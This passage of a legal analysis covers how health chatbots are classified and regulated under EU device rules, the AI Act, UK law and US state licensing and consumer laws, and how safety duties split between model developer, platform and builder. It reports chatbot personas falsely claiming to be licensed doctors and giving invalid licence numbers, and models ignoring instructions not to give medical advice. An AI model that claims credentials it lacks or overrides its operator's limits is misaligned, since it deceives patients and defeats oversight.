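| I | An app that calculates fertility from body temperature and cycle dates | The manufacturer |
| IIa | Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor | A notified body, which reviews some of the documentation |
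| IIb | An app that analyses a user's heartbeat and alerts a doctor to abnormalities | A notified body, in an expanded review with audits |
| III | Image analysis that guides the treatment of acute stroke | A notified body, in a comprehensive review with full audits |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that the maker of a class I device can certify it without outside review and can rely on published literature as evidence. From class IIa upwards, the maker must give the notified body clinical evidence and details of its quality management system, which is its procedures for controlling design, testing and changes. Article 10 of the MDR requires every device manufacturer to have a quality management system, although their summary lists only technical documentation for class I.

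The MDCG's draft guidance on Rule 11 classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software contributes to the decision. Software that diagnoses or treats is class III if the condition is critical, IIb if it is serious and IIa otherwise. Software that only informs a decision is class IIa, even if the condition is critical.

Class I is therefore a narrow category. The MDCG considers that the wording about diagnostic and therapeutic decisions covers practically all medical software. One of its few class I examples is software that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating. A chatbot that qualifies as a device because of its advice will almost always need assessment by a notified body.

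### The study of a chatbot for stroke survivors

The official guidance covers all medical software but gives little detail on individual chatbot replies. Marsfeldt and colleagues examined individual replies in November 2026, using a chatbot that stroke survivors receive when they leave hospital. At home, patients use it to ask health questions, fill in questionnaires about their recovery and get reminders to follow medical advice.

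Two researchers in human-computer interaction drew up the design questions from their experience developing such a chatbot in the Czech Republic. They listed several options for each question and judged how each would affect the chatbot's legal status. Four legal scholars then reviewed the analysis independently and commented in writing. The group discussed its disagreements and repeated the process three times until it reached consensus. Finally, a stroke clinician checked whether the conclusions were clinically plausible.

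The result was ten design questions. The first seven concern answering health questions, the next two concern monitoring recovery, and the last concerns motivation.

| Design question | Legal effect, according to Marsfeldt and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Is it for the general public or a particular patient group? | A focus on one disease, or a place in a hospital's care, usually makes it a device. |
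| What kinds of question should it handle? | The most medically consequential role that the maker intends decides the matter. |
| How directly do replies guide action? | Recommending or checking treatment can make it a device, normally class IIa or higher. |
| Does it offer advice unasked? | This does not make it a device, but can strengthen the case that it is one. |
| What data does it use? | The use matters, not the source. Displaying a medical record is allowed. |
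| How does it generate answers? | This does not affect whether it is a device, but strongly affects how hard it is to prove safe. |
| What happens when users disclose health details? | Using the details to shape a reply can make it a device. |
| What is the collected data for? | Research registries are outside the MDR. Interpreting scores for a patient is usually class IIa or higher. |
| How does it respond to signs of serious danger? | A standard helpline message is not a device function. An automatic alert to a clinician is probably class IIb. |
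| When does encouragement become manipulation? | The AI Act may ban a chatbot that exploits a patient's fear or guilt, whatever its device status. |

The analysis shows how a group of informed lawyers reads the rules, and it carries less weight than a regulator's decision. No regulator or notified body took part, and the four scholars appear to have co-written the paper. The researchers warn that regulators may interpret the rules differently, that a condition other than stroke could change the answer, and that nobody should use their analysis as a compliance blueprint. They also left out the cost of compliance, which may decide the matter for a small company.

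### How a change in the reply can change the legal result

Marsfeldt and colleagues give pairs of similar replies that could have different legal results. These four cover the main differences:

| What changes | Probably outside the MDR | Probably a device function |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Explaining the common symptoms of a stroke | Judging whether the user's own symptoms are signs of a stroke |
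| Personalisation | "30 minutes of exercise a day is good for your well-being" | Recommending the same exercise to lower this user's risk of a second stroke |
| Actionability | "According to your medical record you are supposed to take anticoagulants at noon" | "No, you are supposed to take that at noon" |
| Proactivity | A general tip of the day about staying active | "You may be running low on your prescription—consider requesting a refill" |

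The researchers distinguish four roles. An assistant displays facts, an educator explains them, a coach encourages healthy behaviour, and a clinical expert applies medical knowledge to the user's case, for example by answering whether a patient can drink wine while taking stroke medication. Assistants and educators are usually outside the MDR. A coach can be too if its advice is general and does not aim to influence treatment. A clinical expert is generally in class IIa or higher.

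Many drug leaflets answer that kind of question, so the subject alone doesn't determine the chatbot's role. A chatbot acts as an educator when it repeats a leaflet's warning about alcohol, and as a clinical expert when it checks that warning against the user's diagnosis and other medicines.

They also argue that a chatbot marketed as an "AI doctor" may still be only an educator if it gives general information. This probably understates the importance of the name. The MDR defines a product's intended purpose partly by its labels and promotional material, and calling a product a doctor suggests that it diagnoses and treats people.

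Personalisation alone does not make a chatbot a medical device, since even an assistant may show a user's own record. In the exercise example, the second reply also has a different purpose, to prevent another stroke.

The anticoagulant replies show how fine the distinction can be. Both tell the patient to take the drug at noon, but the second also corrects what the patient believed about the treatment. A language model could give either reply to the same question, so a builder cannot safely base a product's legal status on the phrasing. The paper partly allows for this by saying that an occasional reply outside the intended role does not change the classification, though repeated ones can lead a regulator to reassess the product.

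Proactivity has the weakest effect of the four. Unprompted advice is common in wellness apps, and Marsfeldt and colleagues rate the likelihood that the MDR applies as simply "low" only for a generic tip shown to everyone. They rate it low to moderate for a packing tip given to someone who mentions a trip, and moderate for a seasonal reminder about respiratory infections. They rate it high when the chatbot bases its advice on a known illness or predicts what the patient will need. The refill reminder is a doubtful example of this, because software could work out the date by counting tablets. They themselves point out that an ordinary phone alarm can help people take their medicine without being a device.

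Users can also cause a chatbot to qualify as a medical device by volunteering details about their health. The researchers say its status may stay the same if the developer can guarantee that these details do not influence the reply. This is hard to guarantee because a language model normally uses everything in the conversation. In the 2024 test by Weissman and colleagues, models gave device-like advice despite written instructions not to, which suggests that instructing a model to ignore the details would not be enough.

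Safety features can also make a tool a medical device. A questionnaire that asks about suicidal thoughts creates a foreseeable risk, and the company could be liable under national law if it ignores the answers. But an automatic alert to a clinician could turn a simple data-collection tool into a class IIb device. Directing everyone who gives a worrying answer to a helpline avoids this. General advice to see a doctor does not create a medical purpose either.

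If a tool qualifies as a medical device, how it generates answers affects how easily its maker can prove it is safe. A scripted chatbot is the easiest to check because the maker can review every reply in advance. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative chatbot certified under the MDR. They describe Prof. Valmed, which retrieves information from a controlled set of documents, as the first chatbot certified in class IIb.

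A company can also separate the medical function from the rest of the product. For instance, a general wellness chatbot might use a certified medical module only when it needs one. This matters because an integrated system is classified by its riskiest function, whereas under US law, regulators assess each function individually. However, regulators may still assess the product as a whole if the parts are closely integrated or the company sells them as one clinical service.

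### How the device class affects duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, including risk management, technical documentation, activity logs and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Class IIa, IIb and III chatbots are therefore high-risk, while a class I chatbot normally is not.

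Class I and non-device chatbots can still be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, a separate list of high-risk uses that includes triage of emergency patients. A chatbot that decides how urgently people need emergency care might fall under that entry. Marsfeldt and colleagues also say that a chatbot giving tailored legal advice, for example on when a patient may drive again after a stroke, would probably be high-risk. That seems too broad, because the Annex III entry on justice concerns systems for courts and similar bodies.

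The dates changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Duty | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated text, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
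| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A device already on the market by August 2028 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Replacing the base model might count as such a change.

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the high-risk duties, but left medical devices in it. It also requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product rules protect people well enough to replace particular AI Act duties. This may reduce the duplicate work that device makers would otherwise face under the two laws.

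If a chatbot is neither a device nor high-risk for another reason, only the transparency duties still apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not move. Since that date, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Neither duty requires providers to warn users that the chatbot is not a doctor.

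These duties also apply to companies based outside Europe, because the Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. How the base-model developer and the builder divide the duties is a separate question.

### The proposed revision of the device regulation

The classification rules may soon change. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and its companion regulation on in vitro diagnostics. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* says the package would relax classification for certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says the proposal would also make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. That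 change would weaken the present link between device class and the AI Act.

The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. As of late November 2026, the full Parliament planned to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). That vote will not change the law by itself, because member states' governments must also agree. A company launching now must apply the current Rule 11, but one planning to launch in a year or two has good reason to follow the negotiations.

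### The United Kingdom and Australia

The main statement on general chatbots from the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is still a short blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). According to the post, a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model is likely to be one if it was developed, adapted or "directed toward specifically medical purposes", or if its developer says people can use it medically.

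A builder can therefore create a medical device from a base model that is not itself a medical device. Device makers normally document how they developed their software, but a builder who adapts a language model may have no such records for the model itself. The MHRA acknowledges that this may leave the builder short of evidence, but does not accept it as a reason for an exemption.

The MHRA's later guidance, *Ambient voice technology enabled products* (2026), deals in more detail with related tools that listen to medical appointments and draft notes. Many of these tools run on general-purpose language models. The law firm Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* explains that the MHRA expects makers to plan for foreseeable misuse of such flexible models. The agency treats a general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" as a safety warning, and considers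 it inadequate where better design could reduce the risk.

The guidance is about tools for clinicians, and Bristows finds some of its consequences unclear. The same reasoning seems to apply more strongly to patients, who are less able to recognise bad advice. The MHRA had already discussed the underlying problem at a workshop in its AI Airlock testing programme. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes that a language model does not always produce what its manufacturer intended, especially without suitable guardrails.

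Great Britain still classifies devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from EU directives older than Rule 11. Software that is class IIa in the EU has often been class I in Great Britain. The MHRA is working on new regulations, so this lower classification may not last. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

Australia also looks at the maker's intended purpose, but its classification rules differ. Software that gives a diagnosis or treatment recommendation directly to a patient can fall into a higher class than software that gives the same information to a health professional.

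### Classifying the three versions of the add-on

| | Version A: explains a medicine | Version B: interprets the user's readings | Version C: tells the user to change the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA does not regulate it | Probably a device, but the FDA may not act | A device that the FDA expects to regulate |
| EU device rules | Probably not a device | A device, probably class IIa | A device, probably class IIb |
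| EU AI Act | Transparency duties | Transparency duties, and high-risk duties from August 2028 | Transparency duties, and high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| Great Britain | Arguable | Likely to be a device | Almost certainly a device |

Version A does more than search, so it reaches the fourth step of the MDCG's test, which is whether the software acts for the benefit of individual patients. General information about amlodipine resembles the literature and generic pathways that the MDCG excludes. Marsfeldt and colleagues are less favourable to the company, because they consider that a chatbot aimed at people with a particular disease is usually a device. The MDCG's test is the better guide here, since a medical encyclopedia that covers only one disease still does not treat anyone. The company's position would weaken if a clinic gave the add-on to patients as part of their care, or if the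 add-on began to use readings that people type in.

Version B's assessment that the drug may not be working is information for a treatment decision, so Version B is at least class IIa under Rule 11. A notified body might choose class IIb if it thought false reassurance could lead to serious harm, such as a stroke in someone whose blood pressure stayed dangerously high.

Version C recommends a treatment directly to a patient. If it wrongly doubles the dose for someone whose blood pressure is already low, that person could faint, fall and need surgery for a broken hip, so class IIb fits the risk. The company could argue for class IIa because amlodipine is a common drug and 10 milligrams is an ordinary dose, but no clinician reviews the advice before the patient acts on it. A notified body could consider class III if the add-on accepted patients for whom a wrong dose might be fatal.

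The EU and the United States differ most in practice for Version B. In the United States, the company might launch it and rely on the FDA's decision not to act, but in the EU it would first need a notified body's certificate. Showing only the trend, without judging the drug, would help in both places. In the EU, though, a chart of blood pressure for people with hypertension might still count as monitoring a disease, which is a medical purpose under the MDR.

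## Checking the laws that apply even if the tool is not a device

In the United States, a company can break the law with a health tool even if the FDA does not regulate it. State licensing laws determine who may practise medicine, and consumer-protection laws prohibit companies from misleading the public. Both can apply whether or not the tool is a medical device. Most are state laws, so a company offering a chatbot nationwide has to check many of them.

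### What a licensing law forbids

California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* makes it a crime for a person without a medical licence to:

- practise, or attempt to practise, "any system or mode of treating the sick or afflicted"
- advertise or claim to be practising it
- diagnose, treat, operate on or prescribe for any physical or mental condition.

The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment or both. Anyone who conspires with the offender, or aids or abets the offence, faces the same punishment.

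The section applies even if no one was harmed, no one paid for the advice, and the advice was good. An unlicensed person who correctly diagnoses a stranger with high blood pressure and tells them which drug to take still violates it.

### Whether software or its maker can practise medicine

Section 2052 applies to "any person". Software is not a legal person, so the natural defendant is the company that offers it. The law usually treats a company as a person, but it is unclear whether the company has diagnosed anyone, because its staff wrote the instructions before the user arrived and the model generated the answer.

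The company could compare itself to the publisher of a medical handbook. The state could reply that a handbook does not assess a reader's own symptoms, and that a company that builds a tool to do so is responsible for the result. This argument is stronger against a builder that designed its tool to advise individual patients than against the developer of a general chatbot.

The rule on aiding and abetting may not make the company liable. If only a person can commit the offence, and no person made the diagnosis, there may be no offence for the company to have aided. The rule could matter more for a platform if a court first held that the builder was practising medicine.

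A company might also argue that its chatbot's answers are protected speech. In August 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey licence to consult with patients in the state by telemedicine. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that the court saw the rule as part of a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and did not apply the strictest free-speech test. The decision helps states defend licensing rules for medical advice, but it concerned human doctors.

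Some lawmakers want to settle the question by statute. According to Dechert, New York's Senate Bill S7263 would prohibit a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already stop unlicensed people from giving. It would therefore cover medical advice even from a chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* adds that users could sue over harmful recommendations. The bill is not law. On 5 August, a senator introduced another bill on the same subject, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

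The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) supported a bill that would ban using AI to independently perform clinical functions that legally require a licence. The bill was still pending in August. Its other main duties apply to health facilities, clinics and group practices, so it might not affect a company that deals directly with consumers.

### California's ban on implying a licence

California has already legislated on the narrower issue of how an AI tool presents itself. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) added a four-part section, 4999.9, to the same code, effective 1 January 2026.

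Subdivision (a) puts the state's health care licensing boards in charge of enforcement and lets them seek injunctions and restraining orders. Before this, a board that mainly dealt with doctors or nurses might have doubted its authority over a software company.

Subdivision (b) extends California's existing rules on professional titles to AI. One of these rules, section 2054, bars unlicensed people from using words or letters that suggest they are physicians (Nixon Peabody, *Proposed California law seeks to curb AI tools impersonating health care providers*, 2025). The boards can now enforce such rules against any person or entity that "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the forbidden terms. A builder that names its add-on "Dr Pressure, MD" is clearly at risk. A platform that offers the add-on to the public may also be deploying it. It is less clear whether the developer of the base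 model has developed a system that "uses" a title someone else chose.

The rule covers a system's functionality as well as its advertising, so a company could choose a modest name and still break the rule if its chatbot tells users it is a licensed physician.

Subdivision (c) prohibits any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human (a "natural person") is providing the advice, care, reports or assessments. "Our doctors have reviewed your results" would break this rule if no doctor had seen them. The phrase "AI doctor" does not suggest a human, so subdivision (c) may not cover it, but it could still break one of the title rules under subdivision (b).

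Under subdivision (d), each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The number of violations could grow quickly if a chatbot repeats a false title in thousands of conversations.

An AI tool openly presented as software can explain a test result, name a likely disease or recommend a dose without breaking section 4999.9, although section 2052 might still apply. Section 4999.9 does not require a disclaimer.

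Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules* says the law also covers "design elements", but the enacted text mentions only terms, letters and phrases. A picture of a stethoscope or a white coat therefore probably does not violate the law by itself.

The rule could affect many existing add-ons. In the 2024 count by Chu and colleagues, 59% of the customised health chatbots had a professional title in their name or description. Not all of those titles would be illegal in California, but a builder who uses one should check it against the rules for that profession.

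### Laws in other states

Most of the newer state laws concern mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025 and the other five in 2026.

State laws described as "bans" prohibit different things. The Illinois law bars any individual or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law covers more than AI. Tennessee's law is much narrower. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that it stops developers and deployers from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The law does not prohibit the system's conversations with users.

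Quartz (2026) reports that Utah allows mental health chatbots if they identify themselves as software and their suppliers follow limits on how they use what people tell the chatbots. Texas requires health professionals to tell patients when they use AI in their care, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

| Law | Who must comply | What it forbids | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California § 2052 | Any person | Diagnosing, treating or prescribing without a licence, or advertising to do so | Prosecutors |
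| California § 4999.9 | Developers and deployers of AI | Words that falsely imply a health care licence or a licensed human | Licensing boards |
| Illinois, 2025 | Any person or company | Offering therapy without a licensed professional | The state's licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 |
| Nevada, 2025 | Providers of AI systems | Claiming that AI provides mental health treatment | The state, with fines of up to $15,000 |
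| Utah, 2025 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Hiding that the chatbot is AI, or misusing what users disclose | The consumer-protection division |
| Texas, 2026 | Licensed health professionals | Using AI in care without telling the patient | The attorney general |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Developers and deployers of AI | Presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional | Consumer-protection authorities |

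Newsday describes how Earkick, a chatbot company, responded to the Illinois law. Earkick at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist. It started using the word after users did so in their reviews, because the word helped people find the app, and later dropped it. Removing the word may satisfy a law on advertising, but it does not help if the company is still providing therapy.

Other laws passed in 2026 take effect later. Starting in July 2027, Idaho and Nebraska will prohibit chatbots from claiming to provide professional mental health care. An Oregon law on companion chatbots will let injured users sue starting in January 2027. Rhode Island's start date needs checking, because *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 for the state's therapy law, while *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (Manatt Health, 2026) dates the rules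 for psychotherapy providers from 22 June 2026.

Delaware's law goes beyond mental health. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* says a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, may not hold a nursing licence, and it also covers physicians and physician assistants. AI tools may not use protected titles such as "doctor", "MD" or "nurse", according to the American College of Radiology. An AI system cannot pay a fine or obey an injunction, so the state would presumably have to act against the company behind it. California avoids this problem by naming developers and deployers.

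Most of these laws would not affect a tool that answers questions about blood pressure, infections or diabetes. For treatment advice outside mental health, the main constraint is still the older licensing law, whose application to software is uncertain.

Federal law could displace some state rules. A draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. But Manatt Health notes that the draft exempts laws on the use of AI and laws of general application. Medical licensing laws would therefore probably survive.

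### The cases against Character.AI

Pennsylvania is testing whether a licensing law applies to an AI company. On 1 May 2026 it sued Character Technologies under the state's Medical Practice Act. The company runs Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to fictional characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes what its investigator found.

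The investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

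The state argues that the company itself practised medicine unlawfully by letting the character present itself as a licensed doctor. The state wants an injunction, and under the Act it does not have to show that anyone was injured, which makes the case easier to bring than a claim for compensation. No court had ruled on the allegation when Manatt Health reviewed the case in July.

The company might argue that its characters are fictional and that users write them. That defence would be less convincing for a health add-on, which people use for real information. The case also depends heavily on the false licence, so a win for Pennsylvania would not necessarily make it illegal for a chatbot to discuss treatment while stating clearly that it is software.

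*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports the same problem on other services. A Spotlight PA reporter tried characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, and all of them supplied a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. The test shows that a company cannot rely on a model not to generate false licence claims. It does not show how often ordinary users meet a doctor character, because the reporter sometimes had to create one by writing a description.

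Kentucky's attorney general had already brought an enforcement action in January 2026, which Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* (2026) calls the first against a major companion chatbot provider. The state alleges, among other things, that some chatbots gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) identifies the defendant as Character.AI and says Kentucky relies on consumer law. As of May, Bloomberg had reported no ruling in the Kentucky case.

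Private plaintiffs are making similar claims. For example, the complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* alleges that ChatGPT engaged in the unauthorised practice of medicine.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

A state can bring a consumer-protection case without settling whether software can practise medicine, because it only has to show that the company treated consumers unfairly or misled them. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on this basis on 1 June 2026. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state accuses them of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and playing down dangerous errors. Florida also wants the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (Tom's Hardware).

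OpenAI tried to keep the case in federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The court had not ruled on the request by the end of that month.

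Florida's case is mainly about self-harm, violence, addiction and children's data rather than medical advice, but its legal theory could also apply to a health tool. If a company says its chatbot is safe for medical questions while its own tests show frequent errors, a state could call that claim deceptive.

### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against similar conduct nationwide under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

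The FTC expects a company to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for a health claim before advertising it. A builder that promises "doctor-level answers" therefore needs tests that support the comparison. The FTC applied similar reasoning to DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

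The FTC can demand information from companies, investigate them and order them to change their practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company violates certain rules or later breaks an order. Hogan Lovells notes that the agency took part in inquiries into chatbot safety in 2025. Manatt Health found no new FTC activity on health AI in the second quarter of 2026.

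### Health privacy

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to health care providers, insurers and firms that handle patient data for them, so it usually does not cover a chatbot that people use on their own, but other laws can. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures, and Washington State generally requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than they need to provide the service. California's medical privacy act extends to some businesses that offer health software to consumers. Colorado's 2026 law prohibits chatbots from implying that HIPAA or similar safeguards protect what users say, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health*. In the EU, a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process health information, which is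 a special category of personal data.

### Utah's supervised pilots

Utah offers companies a legal way to let AI make some treatment decisions. Under the state's AI Policy Act, its Office of AI Policy can agree to relax particular state rules for a company that is testing a product under supervision, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox.

Doctronic, the "AI-powered doctor" service, reached an agreement in January 2026 to renew routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. On 20 April the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately, saying that nobody had consulted it and that only licensed practitioners should oversee refills. State officials refused the next day, saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, but they promised to consult the board about future health agreements. By summer, Rock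 Health was describing the renewals as autonomous, which suggests that the pilot had moved beyond the phase in which a physician reviewed each one first.

In October, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Starting a drug requires more judgment than renewing one, because no doctor has already chosen it for the patient. The system can select only from a short list of treatments that people apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how supervision changes as the pilot grows:

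| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The stages let the state collect evidence while mistakes are still easy to catch. Acne is a relatively safe place to start because a poor choice of cream is unlikely to be fatal. Good results with acne would be weak evidence that an AI system could safely adjust heart drugs or insulin.

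A Utah agreement does not change the law in other states or exempt a product from the FDA's device rules. Few other states have a working equivalent. Texas has a sandbox, but Manatt Health found no publicly reported use of it. Connecticut's plan for one is not due until 2028. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created a licence for AI medical providers, but both legislatures adjourned without passing them.

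### Applying these laws to the blood-pressure add-on

Version A carries little licensing risk because it does not assess a particular patient. A state could consider Version B's comments on the user's readings and medicine to be a diagnosis or part of treatment. The company could answer that it is comparing numbers with a published target, and no court has settled the question.

Version C is the most likely to persuade a court that a company can practise medicine, because an unlicensed person who told a patient to double a dose would clearly risk prosecution under section 2052. The company could ask Utah for a supervised pilot or have a licensed doctor make each decision. The doctor would generally need a licence in the patient's state, as New Jersey's telemedicine rule requires.

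The versions rank differently under Section 4999.9 because it concerns how the tool presents itself. Version A would violate it if the company called the add-on a licensed cardiologist, while Version C could comply if the company accurately described it as software. The company should also ask each version whether it is a doctor and whether it has a licence, since a false answer could violate the section even if the advertising is accurate.

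## Dividing safety duties between the base-model developer, the platform and the builder

If Version B of the blood-pressure add-on tells someone that an average of 152 over 94 is nothing to worry about, the cause could be the base model's training, a change the platform made overnight or an out-of-date leaflet. A different company controls each of these. The practical approach is to give each safety task to the company that can see the problem and fix its cause, but for some problems no single company can do both.

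### What each company can see and change

The base-model developer decides what the model learns, how it responds by default when someone describes an emergency, and how reliably it follows a builder's instructions. The developer can test these things on a large scale before release, but it usually knows little about any particular add-on and cannot check answers against leaflets it has never seen.

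The platform decides which add-ons the public can find, and can remove them. It also controls features such as age limits, the button for reporting a bad answer and any memory of earlier chats. On ChatGPT, the platform stores the conversations, and the builder of a custom GPT cannot read them.

The builder writes the instructions, picks the sources and makes the claims to the public. It should know more about blood-pressure medicines than the base-model developer or the platform does, but it usually knows the least about the model.

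Some failures clearly belong to one company:

| Failure | Company best placed to prevent it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests a dose despite a clear instruction not to | Base-model developer | Only it can retrain the model |
| The add-on repeats advice from a withdrawn leaflet | Builder | It chose the leaflet |
| The description promises more than anyone has tested | Builder | It wrote the description |
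| A banned add-on returns under a new name | Platform | It controls who can publish |
| An old reading from another chat distorts the answer | Platform | It runs the memory feature |

In a 2024 test by Weissman and colleagues, GPT-4 did not follow its instructions in any of the emergency scenarios. The builder of a separate app can partly guard against this by having a second program check each answer before the user sees it. A custom GPT doesn't allow such a check, so its builder can only rewrite the instructions, narrow the subject or withdraw the tool.

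Other failures can be missed because no single company has all the information needed to spot them. Suppose a new version of the base model reassures people more often. The developer doesn't know that a blood-pressure add-on depended on the old behaviour, and the add-on's builder may not hear about the change. Similarly, if the add-on makes the same mistake in hundreds of conversations, the platform has the records but may not recognise the medical error, and the builder, who would recognise it, can't see them.

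Emergencies are another example. The builder might sensibly tell the model to discuss only blood-pressure medicines. If a user then reports a reading of 190 over 125 and blurred vision, that restriction could make the model less likely to tell them to get emergency help, as it might normally do. The developer's tests of the model and the builder's review of its own instructions could both miss this problem, because it appears only when the model and the instructions are combined.

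A company that fills all three roles, as OpenAI does with Health in ChatGPT, can close these gaps by having its teams share information. Separate companies need a contract, or at least published rules, to do so.

### What the platforms require of builders

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict medical uses in their terms, but the restrictions differ enough that the same add-on could comply with one company's terms and break another's.

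OpenAI's usage policies, as revised on 29 October 2025, prohibit using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, including medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. The previous version was more specific, requiring builders to arrange review by a qualified professional and to tell users about the AI and its limitations. Some news reports took the revision to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health, which OpenAI denied.

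Whether Version B complies is unclear, because OpenAI's rule requires appropriate involvement without specifying whether a doctor has to approve each answer or only the instructions used to produce the answers. The state licensing laws are just as uncertain on this point.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 15 September 2025 is clearer and harder to satisfy. It treats medical guidance as a high-risk use, but not wellness advice on matters such as sleep and exercise. For high-risk uses, a qualified professional must review the output before the consumer receives it, and the builder must disclose the use of AI. The 2025 revision clarified that these requirements apply to consumer products, not business-to-business services. An add-on that answers within seconds can hardly meet the review requirement, so Version B would need a different design.

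Google's additional terms for the Gemini API, through which builders call its models, were the strictest of the three at the end of 2025. They barred builders from using the service in clinical practice, to give medical advice, or in any way that a medical device regulator oversees or has to approve. Version B would break terms like these even if it were certified in Europe, because they rule out any product that needs the certificate.

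All three companies leave the builder responsible for the finished product. OpenAI, for instance, tells customers in its business terms to evaluate whether the output is accurate and suitable for their purpose. These documents change, so a builder should keep a dated copy of the version it relied on. A builder that needs an exception for a regulated product should get it in writing before starting development.

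The developers' own health products do not always meet the requirements these rules set for builders. For example, Health in ChatGPT explains a user's test results without a professional reviewing each answer. OpenAI would presumably say that this is information rather than advice that requires a licence. A builder could say the same about Version B, but OpenAI would decide whether to accept the argument.

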